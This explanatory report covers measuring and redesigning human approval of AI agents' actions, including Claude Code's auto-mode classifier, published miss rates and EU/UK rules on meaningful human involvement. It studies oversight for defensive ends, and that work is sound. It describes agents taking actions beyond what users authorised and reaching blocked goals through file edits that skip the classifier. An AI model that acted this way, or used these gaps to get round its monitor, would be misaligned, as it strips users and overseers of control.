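A fall from 32 catches to 18 is too large to blame on luck, but a fall to 27 might not be. A control chart lets the manager decide in advance where to draw the line. It plots a rate over time around a centre line, which is the usual rate, and marks limits that chance alone will rarely cross. An online statistics text from eCampusOntario gives the lower limit as:

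Lower limit = p̄ − z × √(p̄ × (1 − p̄) ÷ n)

Here p̄ is the baseline catch rate, n is the number of tests in the quarter and z is the number of standard deviations, usually 3. With a baseline of 80% and 40 tests, the limit is:

80% − 3 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 40) = 80% − 19% = 61%

An office falls below the limit and sets off the alarm if it catches 24 or fewer of its 40 tests. Tampa, at 45%, is well below the limit. Denver, at 78%, is above it, as an office with 27 catches would be. Clerks whose true catch rate was still 80% would score 24 or lower only about once in 340 quarters.

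A perfect score is above the upper limit of 99%, so it is also worth investigating. The clerks may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the tests.

Denver's result doesn't prove that its clerks are as good as they were. By Wilson's formula, 31 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate between 63% and 88%. If the true rate had dropped to 70%, the chart would give an alarm in only 12% of quarters, so the manager would wait more than two years for one on average. NCSS's *P Charts*, part of the documentation for a statistics program, says that these charts are good at detecting sudden changes but poor at detecting small shifts and gradual drifts. If the true catch rate fell steadily by two percentage points a quarter, it would take ten quarters to cross the limit.

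Declines are easier to detect over longer periods. Combining a year's 160 tests raises the lower limit to 71%, so a lasting fall to 70% would trigger an alarm about half the time. A run of low quarters is also evidence of a decline, since all six quarters in a given stretch would fall below 80% by chance only about once in 220 times.

The baseline should come from several early quarters, because a single result of 32 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 65% to 90%. The manager should then keep it fixed. If the software keeps recalculating the centre line from recent results, the line will fall as the clerks' results fall, and a slow decline may never set off an alarm.

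### Small teams and few tests

The formula requires enough tests to expect at least five catches and five misses, according to SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts*. At a baseline of 80%, that means at least 25 tests. For an office with 10 tests a quarter, the formula would give an impossible upper limit of 118%.

Such an office has to use the binomial distribution, which gives the exact chance of each possible score. To keep false alarms below 0.3% a quarter, it would have to set the alarm at three catches or fewer. But clerks whose true rate had fallen to 45%, as in Tampa, would still score four or more in 73% of quarters. The office can add up the results for a year or accept more false alarms. With 40 tests and limits at two standard deviations, the alarm moves up to 26 catches and goes off by chance in about 2% of quarters. That is a reasonable rate if an alarm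 leads only to a closer look at recent approvals.

Charts for individual clerks need far more tests than this. If five clerks share 40 tests a quarter, each gets eight. A clerk with a true catch rate of 80% has a 6% chance of missing at least half of them. Over a year, the chance that at least one of five equally good clerks will have such a quarter is 69%.

A team's catch rate can also change when its members change. If Tampa replaced two experienced clerks with beginners, the rate could fall even if nobody became less attentive.

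### Different kinds of request

One overall rate can hide a serious failure. Suppose 20 of the 40 tests are duplicate invoices and 20 are changed bank details. Clerks normally catch 19 of the duplicates and 13 of the changed bank details, for the usual total of 32. In the next quarter, they still catch 19 duplicates but only 6 changes to bank details. The total is 25 out of 40, or 63%, just above the lower limit, even though clerks now miss 70% of the requests that resemble the Harlow fraud. A separate chart for bank details would trigger an alarm, because the 30% catch rate is below that chart's lower limit of 33%.

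The number of planted errors caught also depends on the mix of tests. If the company had planted 8 duplicates and 32 changed bank details, clerks with unchanged skills would be expected to catch about 28 instead of 32.

Approval rates need the same breakdown, since a shift from one-off invoices to monthly rent payments would probably raise them by itself.

### Finding out why the rate fell

An alarm shows that reviewers are catching less, but not why. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), guidance written for the Australian government, offers a useful comparison. Besides planted tests, it proposes replaying past near-misses in the approval stream. People first establish the right answer for past cases, with enough time and resources, and then compare it with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

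Tampa could adapt this by giving its clerks 40 similar tests outside the queue. If they catch 32 outside the queue but only 18 in it, they still have the skill, and the company should look at workload and attention. If they catch 18 in both settings, the cause may be lost skills, a poor screen or tests that have become harder.

### Counting a rubber-stamped agent as more autonomous

A draft standard for banks would change an agent's classification when review becomes a formality. Hsu and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI benchmarking non-profit MLCommons, circulated the draft for comment in September 2026. In their Agent Reliability Profile, a bank states how autonomous an agent is, where it works, which actions it may take and what controls apply to it, and gives the evidence for each claim.

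The draft has five levels of autonomy. At T0, the agent can only read or make suggestions. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4, it acts within fixed limits without anyone approving actions as they happen. If the logs of a T2 agent consistently show reflexive acceptance, the draft classifies the agent as T3, regardless of its settings.

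To tell worse review from a better agent, an assessor looks at approval times, edits and rejections, and at the quality of a sample of reviews. The assessor also checks whether the screen names the specific resource the action will affect and shows the consequences. The draft adds periodic "habituation tests", which use planted proposals that are materially wrong but harmless and that the bank blocks. Even an independent assessor needs the bank's approval logs, because a test environment can't show whether staff examine requests.

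Reclassification holds a bank responsible for how review works in practice without accusing any particular clerk. But several of the indicators can't distinguish worse review from a better agent. Under the draft, T2 reviewers are expected to take time over approvals and sometimes to edit or reject. Denver's clerks will do less of all three simply because their agent has improved, so an assessor who relied on those signs could move Denver to T3 for the wrong reason. The habituation test would prevent that, but the draft says only that the test and the other indicators "may be important to consider".

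Tampa's setup may also fall short of T3. A T3 agent is supposed to ask for help when something is wrong, so a person who receives a request knows to pay attention. Tampa's agent asks for approval of every payment above $1,000, and the clerk can't tell from a request whether it needs care.

Hsu and colleagues don't give a catch rate, review time or rejection rate at which T2 becomes T3. They acknowledge that the link between the indicators and the levels still needs to be validated in practice. They also list as open questions which log patterns show careful review and how the minimum should differ between fields. For now, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a catch rate of 45% still counts as approval by a person.

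### Learning to spot the tests

Reviewers who recognise planted tests can reject those and approve everything else. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that airport screeners might even start searching for flaws in the projected images instead of for weapons. Replacing some of the tests may not be enough. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images every year, yet scores kept rising, perhaps partly because screeners had become familiar with the images.

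Forensic laboratories have shown that test cases can pass for real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* points out that declared tests have limited value because analysts know they are being tested. Houston's crime laboratory therefore submits samples with known answers as if they came from real cases. Its staff first studied how each department receives evidence, so that the samples would arrive in the usual way. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts spotted only 51 of the 901 tests completed from 2015 to 2018, though some may have had suspicions they didn't report.

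If clerks recognise some of the tests, their catch rate can stay steady even as their review gets worse. If Tampa's clerks recognised half of the tests at sight and caught 45% of the rest, they would score 29 out of 40, and the chart would give no alarm. Recognition is unlikely to lower the catch rate, so a fall is more trustworthy than a steady score. The company could let clerks mark any request they suspect is a test. If they mark many more tests than real bad requests, the tests need rewriting.

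### Slowing down for show

Clerks who know that the manager watches the log can leave requests open for longer, open every document, or make a trivial edit. A bank that wants to keep its T2 classification might encourage this, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have an incentive to seek a favourable classification.

Planted tests are harder to game in this way, because a clerk who waits 30 seconds without reading will still miss them. A clerk could catch more tests by rejecting more of everything, but then the approval rate would fall. In Denver, where clerks reject 30 of every 1,000 requests, the false alarm rate can't be much above 3% even if every rejection was a mistake. It is therefore hard for clerks to fake a high catch rate while approving most requests, unless they recognise the tests.

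### Surveillance and punishment

The objection to monitoring employees is harder to answer. Hsu and colleagues say that approval indicators and habituation tests require labour protections and safeguards against punitive use, but they don't say what these should be. Mitchell and colleagues, who also favour planted errors, leave the trade-off to further work.

In aviation, test scores can come to affect individual screeners. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass an exam before returning to work. Some airports also reward or penalise staff for their scores. Yet in the last half-year that Buser and colleagues studied, 82% of screeners had seen too few projected images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, the minimum usually advised when a score affects someone's job. None had seen enough for 0.9. If airports acted on those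 scores, some of the outcomes would have been due to chance.

The payments company has even fewer tests per person, which gives it a statistical reason, as well as an ethical one, to judge only the team. Before the tests begin, it can make a written agreement with the clerks that specifies who may see individual results and bars anyone from using them for pay or discipline. This also removes a motive for gaming the tests. But in an office of five, a manager can often guess who missed a test, and clerks who don't trust the company can't easily check whether it keeps the agreement.

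### From tests to real cases

Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. The best evidence comes from airports, where screeners with higher projection scores also did better in covert tests. But Buser and colleagues cite earlier work by Mitroff and colleagues, who found a moderate correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another. Covert tests are also staged, and they use the same categories of item as the projected images. Payment fraud changes, so the next scheme may not resemble any test case the company has planted.

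A bad score is more informative than a good one. If Tampa's clerks miss 22 of 40 requests built from familiar errors, they are unlikely to do better against new kinds of fraud. Denver's 31 catches are weaker evidence about how its clerks would handle new fraud, so Denver still needs to re-review a random sample of its approvals and trace later complaints back to them.

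## What should change when review has lapsed?

Suppose Tampa's clerks, who stopped only 18 of 40 planted tests in their normal queue, do much better on similar tests outside it. More training would then do little. The manager would have to change the work instead, by sending the clerks fewer requests, redesigning the requests, letting software do some of the checking, or no longer requiring approval.

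The manager should first recheck the largest payments already approved and any that went to a new account. At 25 misses per 1,000 requests, an office that handles 1,000 requests a week sends out about 325 bad payments in a quarter. A supplier who was paid twice may well return the money, but only if somebody asks for it.

### Fewer requests

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires:

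r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of reviews so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous request. r is 100% up to l = C, then falls by two percentage points with every review until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, r is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 50% at the 50th review and reaches the 20% floor at the 65th.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most chosen to be hard to judge. Turan had labelled 83 of them dangerous. Software scored each action's risk, sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer and let the rest run. With C = 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything. At the best threshold, the reviewer saw 64% of all actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw a smaller share, too many dangerous actions ran without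 review.

This is a simulation with no human participants. Turan acknowledges that the advantage of partial review follows from the assumed fatigue. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but measured catch rates were about 60% in Yan's short experiment and about 17% early in a session in Anthropic's trial.

In the simulation, only the reviewer can stop a dangerous action, so a lower starting catch rate reduces the share caught at every threshold in proportion. If a fresh reviewer caught 17% and then declined at the same relative pace, 90% of the dangerous actions would get through at the best threshold and 93% with full review. The best threshold stays the same, but its advantage over full review drops from 15 percentage points to under 3. Cutting requests should therefore help most where capable reviewers are overloaded, as in Tampa, and least where people barely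 read from the start. There is little experimental evidence on this, and in Yan's study, software cut the prompts from 18 to 10 but the catch rate did not rise.

Dropping requests also gives up whatever reviewers would have caught among them. To stop as many bad requests as before, reviewers need a higher catch rate on the rest:

Catch rate needed = old catch rate ÷ share of bad requests that still reach the gate

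Suppose 400 of Tampa's 1,000 weekly requests repeat last month's payment exactly, with the same payee, account and amount, and one of the 45 bad requests is among them. The clerks would then have to catch 46% of the other 44, up from 45%. If nine of the bad requests were among the 400, the clerks would have to catch 56% of the other 36. Re-reviewing a random sample of repeat payments would help show which case applies.

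Two agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Colleagues may also disagree about which requests are safe to drop. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The personas were meant to differ, so real colleagues could agree more or less.

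### Different requests

Of the possible redesigns, changing what the screen shows has the best trial evidence. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 55% of bad requests when they saw a short description and 24% when the display showed the action's overall effect. In Tampa, that would mean showing the old and new account numbers side by side.

Another option is to review a whole plan before the agent starts, so that one decision replaces dozens. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, but that doesn't show how many bad plans they catch. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The agent may still depart from the plan, so software has to stop it if it does.

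An agent can do damage even when it follows its plan. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to delete temporary build files and rebuild a program. The same command deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a file in each project determines what the command does.

Reviewing in batches reduces interruptions and lets a clerk compare forty payments on one page, with unusual ones at the top. But if the page has an "approve all" button, the clerk can approve every payment without checking any of them. Batching works only if nothing irreversible happens before the review. There seems to be no published comparison of catch rates for batches and single requests, so an office that tries batches should plant tests in them to measure how many problems reviewers catch.

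In a third redesign, the reviewer gives a judgement before seeing the agent's proposal. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before they form their own. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier tests of designs that make people think harder before or while they receive an AI's help, but those tests were about advice in general, not approval gates.

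In the Harlow case, the screen could have shown the clerk the invoice and asked for the account number and amount. The clerk would have typed the account ending 7702, and the software would have detected that the agent had proposed one ending 3391, even if the clerk hadn't noticed the mismatch. At a minute each, checking every request this way would take about 17 hours a week, but checking 50 payments to changed accounts would take 50 minutes.

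#### Who reviews, and for how long

An agent's user has to judge its actions while also wanting the task finished. Having someone else review the actions removes that conflict, though the new reviewer will know less about the task. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that a separate reviewer might matter most for developers who give agents more autonomy in planning, architecture, or security and compliance work. These developers more often approved all seven types of action in the survey without close review. Among careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap that chance could easily produce. The survey doesn't show that a separate reviewer would catch more problems.

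Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. Their position paper bases these proposals on research on attention and automation in other fields, and reports no trial of them. Turan's formula predicts that rotation would greatly reduce the number of dangerous actions missed. If those actions are spread evenly among the 125, one reviewer with C = 25 misses 52% of them, two who split the work miss 23%, and five miss none. (Turan's own figure for one reviewer is 57%, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the list.) But the formula predicts no misses for five reviewers because it assumes that fresh reviewers never err. It also has no term for recovery, so it can't indicate how long a break should be.

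Tampa could run its own test of rotation by using it in alternate weeks and comparing the catch rates on planted tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 65%, it would need about 96 planted tests under each arrangement. At 20 a week, that would take about ten weeks. The same design works for breaks or judgement-first screens.

Telling people to be more careful is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some knowingly skipped checks, and one of them said, "I do not think it is an awareness problem", and blamed a lack of discipline. Others noticed the lapse only when something visibly failed, as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. People in the first group already know what a reminder would tell them, and those in the second may not realise that it applies to them.

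### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Software can also take over some of the review. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, each action goes through these steps in order until one settles it:

1. The user's rules can allow the action, deny it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends allow-rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
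2. Reading files and editing files in the working directory need no further check, with exceptions such as edits to protected files.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks the action.

Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives an immediate yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged. In the company's tests, adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%.

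The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and it withholds tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. This leaves the classifier with less context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier may be unable to determine whose job it is.

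When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In a session with nobody to prompt, the blocked action doesn't run.

This fallback depends on the classifier blocking actions, so it can't catch a dangerous action that the classifier allows. A user who wants to see every deployment to a live system has to write a rule that requires an approval prompt. The classifier also follows an instruction such as "don't push", but a deny rule is more reliable because the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

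### Why the published miss rates differ

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, which used a set of tasks called AmPermBench. The table compares its results with Anthropic's and with those of the later test in *Shall We Approve?*. One of Anthropic's results comes from a pilot with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety.

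| Test of auto mode | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real incidents | 52 actions that employees had refused or that someone flagged later | 17% missed |
| Anthropic, tester trial | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% missed |
| Anthropic, pilot with Apollo | Synthetic attacks | 12% missed, then 7% after improvements |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 actions beyond what the user had authorised | 81% missed |
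| *Shall We Approve?*, general tasks | 682 tasks in which an obvious approach does harm | 14.8% ended in harm (19.7% with no approval) |
| *Shall We Approve?*, hidden harm | 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool | 62.7% ended in harm (71.6% with no approval) |

The cases differ greatly in difficulty. Anthropic's testers saw plainly destructive commands. Ji and colleagues gave the agent 128 requests, many of them vague, such as cancelling "my stale job" for a certain ticket, and placed the right job among similar ones that it must not touch. They say their rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests measure different work. Anthropic's figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, for which Wilson's formula gives a range of 9% to 30%.

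Another part of the gap comes from actions that never reached the classifier. Of the 253 actions in AmPermBench that changed something, 93 were file edits that bypassed it. When the usual command for removing a job wasn't available, the agent could edit a list of jobs instead. Of the 142 unsafe actions, 91 reached the classifier, which blocked 27. The formula from the earlier discussion of ungated actions gives: 64% reached the check × 30% caught = 19% stopped.

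Auto mode also blocked 20% of the safe actions in AmPermBench, so overall it was no more likely to block an unsafe action than a safe one. Its block rates varied widely by task. It blocked 47% of unsafe job cancellations and 11% of safe ones, but rarely stopped unsafe deletions of stored files.

The figures from *Shall We Approve?* count tasks that ended in harm. They aren't miss rates, because they leave out dangerous attempts that failed and partly reflect the agent's own caution. The fair comparison is with the same agent running without approval, although that baseline ran in different software. The researchers also ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model instead of an Anthropic one, and they were promoting a rival system, Caper.

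Auto mode has also changed since Ji and colleagues tested it in April with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has added many blocking rules, including one against changes on a shared computing cluster that affect more than what the user named. According to Anthropic's September documentation, auto mode still exempts ordinary file edits in the working directory.

Results on the hidden-harm tasks suggest that giving the approver better evidence works better than making the check stricter. Each dangerous task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An AI approver that read the full conversation let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Caper first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, then gives the same approver a short report of what changed. With that report, the approver let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous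 tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. The people in Hossain and colleagues' trial also needed better evidence.

This works only for effects the software can contain and undo, so Caper disconnects the copy from the network. A payments company can't rehearse a transfer at its bank, but it can work out in advance that the money would go to an account added to the supplier file yesterday.

### A check needs its own catch rate

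Published results range from 7% to 81%, so Tampa can't rely on a vendor's figure to predict how many bad payments a check would miss. The company has to measure the check on its own requests, as it measures the clerks. AI reviewers can do very poorly on work that their makers didn't test. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), AI tools reviewed files of instructions for coding agents, and two of them found only 3.9% and 3.2% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. One tool praised a folder structure even though the file referred to a folder that didn't exist.

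Tampa can run the check alongside the clerks for a month without letting it decide anything. Both would receive the same planted tests, and a senior colleague would re-review a random sample of the requests that the check would have allowed. The company also needs to measure the check's false alarm rate. It needs to sample actions that skip the check too, since it would otherwise miss unsafe file edits like those in AmPermBench.

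Software is easier to test than a clerk because it doesn't tire or need a realistic queue. The company can give it 300 bad requests in an afternoon. If it stops all 300, its miss rate for requests of that kind could still be as high as 1.3% by Wilson's formula. The company should repeat the test whenever the model, the rules or the agent changes.

For work such as detecting bank fraud, where the correct answers eventually become known, Turan likewise recommends measuring the person and the software against those answers and using whichever predicts better.

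Combining an automated check with human review doesn't always help. Suppose a check flags 85% of bad payments and a clerk decides whether to release each flagged payment. If the clerk wrongly releases one in five of the flagged bad payments, the combined catch rate is 68%, compared with 85% if the check had blocked everything it flagged. The clerk is useful for releasing good payments that the check stopped, so the company has to weigh those against the bad payments the clerk releases.

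### When to remove a gate

A low catch rate alone is not enough reason to remove a gate. Tampa's clerks stop only 45% of bad payments, but that is still about 20 a week. Reviewing the week's 1,000 requests at 30 seconds each takes a little over eight hours, or 25 minutes per bad payment stopped. Unless bad payments cost very little, the company should keep the gate while improving it.

The answer changes if something else would stop the same payments. If a tested check stops 40 of the 45 and the clerks catch one of the remaining five, their eight hours of review now stop one additional payment a week. The answer also changes if mistakes are quick to correct. Suppose 300 weekly requests only change an invoice's status label, and one of them is wrong and takes ten minutes to correct. Reading them all takes two and a half hours, so the company should stop requiring approval for these requests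 even if the clerks catch every mistake.

Besides catching bad actions, however, people can correct errors, supply missing context and respond to changes in what the task requires. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems in which agents that worked with a person performed better than fully autonomous ones. Those studies compared task performance, so they don't show that approving each action prevents harm, but they suggest that a company that removes approval prompts should still let people steer the agent.

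Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a checkpoint where people rarely intervene may still be necessary for audit or accountability, and that a bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls. The piece cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent, so an unexamined checkpoint can be expensive.

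The case for accountability is that a named person has the authority to refuse, must answer for the decision and has a reason to ask questions before signing. That case is weaker when the person has 1,000 requests to answer and no time to read them, because the signature then mainly determines who gets the blame. It might be better for a manager to sign off once a day after seeing the totals, the new accounts and everything the check blocked, with the power to hold the whole batch. The company shouldn't count that sign-off as a control on individual payments unless it has measured what the manager catches.

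Some users of auto mode already divide their work in this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each tool call by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for coding but approves the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. These are customer stories on the vendor's own site, so they show what a few satisfied users do, not whether it works. Both engineers kept manual approval where a mistake would be hard to reverse or would affect other people.

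When the company removes the approval gate, it should start with one narrow class of requests, such as exact repeats of earlier payments below a fixed amount. It should decide beforehand what would bring the gate back, for instance two bad payments in a sample of 200, and keep re-reviewing a random sample of these requests. Clerks should also process some invoices by hand each week so that they can still recognise a bad one if the gate returns after a year.

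## What do laws and supervisors require?

Before a company removes a gate or shortens its log, it has to check whether a law requires the gate or the full log. The main laws on AI and automated decisions don't require either for supplier payments like Harlow's. The logging and oversight rules in the EU's AI Act apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, which don't include paying invoices. Data protection law restricts automated decisions about people, so that restriction doesn't apply to decisions about Harlow Packaging, which is a company. Ordinary accounting and fraud rules still apply, whether a person or an agent prepares the payment.

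The rules are different for hiring. Suppose the payments company opens offices in Dublin and London and uses an agent to screen job applications there. The agent proposes rejections, and a hiring manager approves or overturns each one. The AI Act would cover this approval step in Dublin, and data protection law would cover it in both cities.

### What the AI Act asks for

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. A company that builds a hiring agent for its own use is both. Four articles deal with logs and human oversight.

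| Article | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
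| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The wording of the four articles didn't change.

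A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, unless replacing its language model, which developers do often, counts as a significant change. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's duties. It could limit Articles 12, 14 and 19 for AI in those products, but not Article 26.

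Once the rules apply, an authority investigating a rejected job application in Dublin could demand the logs, but they might contain little about the hiring manager. Article 12 gives the purposes of logging, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but doesn't list the fields a hiring agent must log. It doesn't expressly require a copy of what was on the manager's screen, or even the manager's answer. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Logs for these systems must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

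The minimum retention period is also short. Harlow complained eight months after the payment, so a company that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have had the ones it needed to investigate.

Article 12 doesn't mention protection against tampering either. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues that the article in effect requires records that a stranger can verify without trusting the company. The advice is sound but goes beyond Article 12's wording, and the writer makes a tool for signing logs. Article 15 does require resistance to attacks by unauthorised outsiders, but the engineer who might rewrite the Harlow record works for the company.

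A hiring manager who approves every rejection could also go unnoticed. Article 14 requires the provider to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but not to check whether they have it. Article 26 requires the manager to have competence, training, authority and support, but a person with all of these can still click through 200 applications in ten minutes. Providers must declare the AI system's accuracy under Article 15, but the Act has no such rule for the people who review the system's output.

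Article 9 might fill this gap, because it requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. A provider that counts human review as protection against a risk arguably has to test the review too, though the article doesn't state this explicitly. Providers also usually have no access to their customers' staff.

### The unfinished logging standard

Technical standards are supposed to supply the details that Article 12 leaves out. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, can presume that it meets the matching part of the Act.

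Two draft standards cover logging. The European one, prEN 18229-1, is the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities and an information model for recording events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and that neither standard was finished. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the European version of the international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives a publication date of 14 June 2027. That would leave companies less than six months before the rules for hiring systems begin.

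According to VDE, a German technical association, the European draft's topics include how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and which events deployers need for monitoring. Human approval isn't a separate topic, so one provider could decide to log approvals and another provider of a similar agent could decide not to.

### When a person's part in a decision counts

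Data protection law attaches extra duties to decisions that have no real reviewer, rather than telling companies to add one. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A company can avoid the article by having a person make the decision, so what that person has to do matters a great deal.

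In guidelines they revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement in a decision must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If somebody routinely applies an automated result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as automated.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

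This is close to treating a low override rate as evidence. But the court did not set a threshold or examine how carefully the bank's staff had read the file. A lender might follow nearly every score because its staff checked each case and agreed. Under SCHUFA, a manager's signature doesn't settle who decided in the case of the Dublin hiring agent. If managers approve 97% of the agent's proposed rejections, a court could ask whether the agent was in practice making the decisions.

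Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The equivalent provision for police and other law enforcement bodies, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same words and took full effect on 5 February 2026.

Unlike EU law, UK law now allows most automated decisions as long as the organisation applies safeguards, such as telling people about the decision and letting them contest it. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health information. A London employer whose managers don't read applications has therefore made automated decisions. These aren't necessarily unlawful, but the employer owes the applicants those safeguards.

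The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), states that a reviewer should assess every decision about a person before it takes effect, take the relevant data into account, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. Checking a few cases at random isn't enough, because the unchecked ones have had no human involvement. The guidance also tells organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

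In a recruitment case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated. Decisions about other candidates in the same recruitment round can still count as human.

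Most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested the tools were making them in practice. Employers couldn't consistently show how they kept busy managers from relying too heavily on the scores. A log of which applications each manager opened, and for how long, would be obvious evidence, though the ICO sets no minimum reading time.

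The clearest statement about agreement rates is an older one from the ICO. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator said that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions may then count as solely automated. A reviewer with a 99% approval rate and good evidence of careful checks would therefore not be flagged. The "mystery shopping" that the ICO suggests is one way to produce such evidence.

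EPIC, a US privacy group, objected that a system could fall outside the ICO's guidance if a human pressed a button while the machine made all the meaningful decisions. The draft closes that loophole on paper, because an unexamined click doesn't count as meaningful involvement. But a rejected applicant in London can't see how long the manager spent on the application. If the employer says that a person decided, the applicant may never learn that the safeguards should have applied.

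#### Agents that take many small decisions

An agent may make dozens of choices before a person sees anything. The hiring agent might choose which qualifications to search for, discard incomplete applications, rank the rest, and then ask the manager to approve a shortlist of ten. The manager may study all ten carefully without learning about the applicants the agent rejected.

In October 2026, the ICO asked for evidence on how organisations handle such risks. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, because human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions won't necessarily be meaningful. Organisations should also be able to reconstruct what happened if an agent behaves unexpectedly, and the ICO suggests logging as a way to do this.

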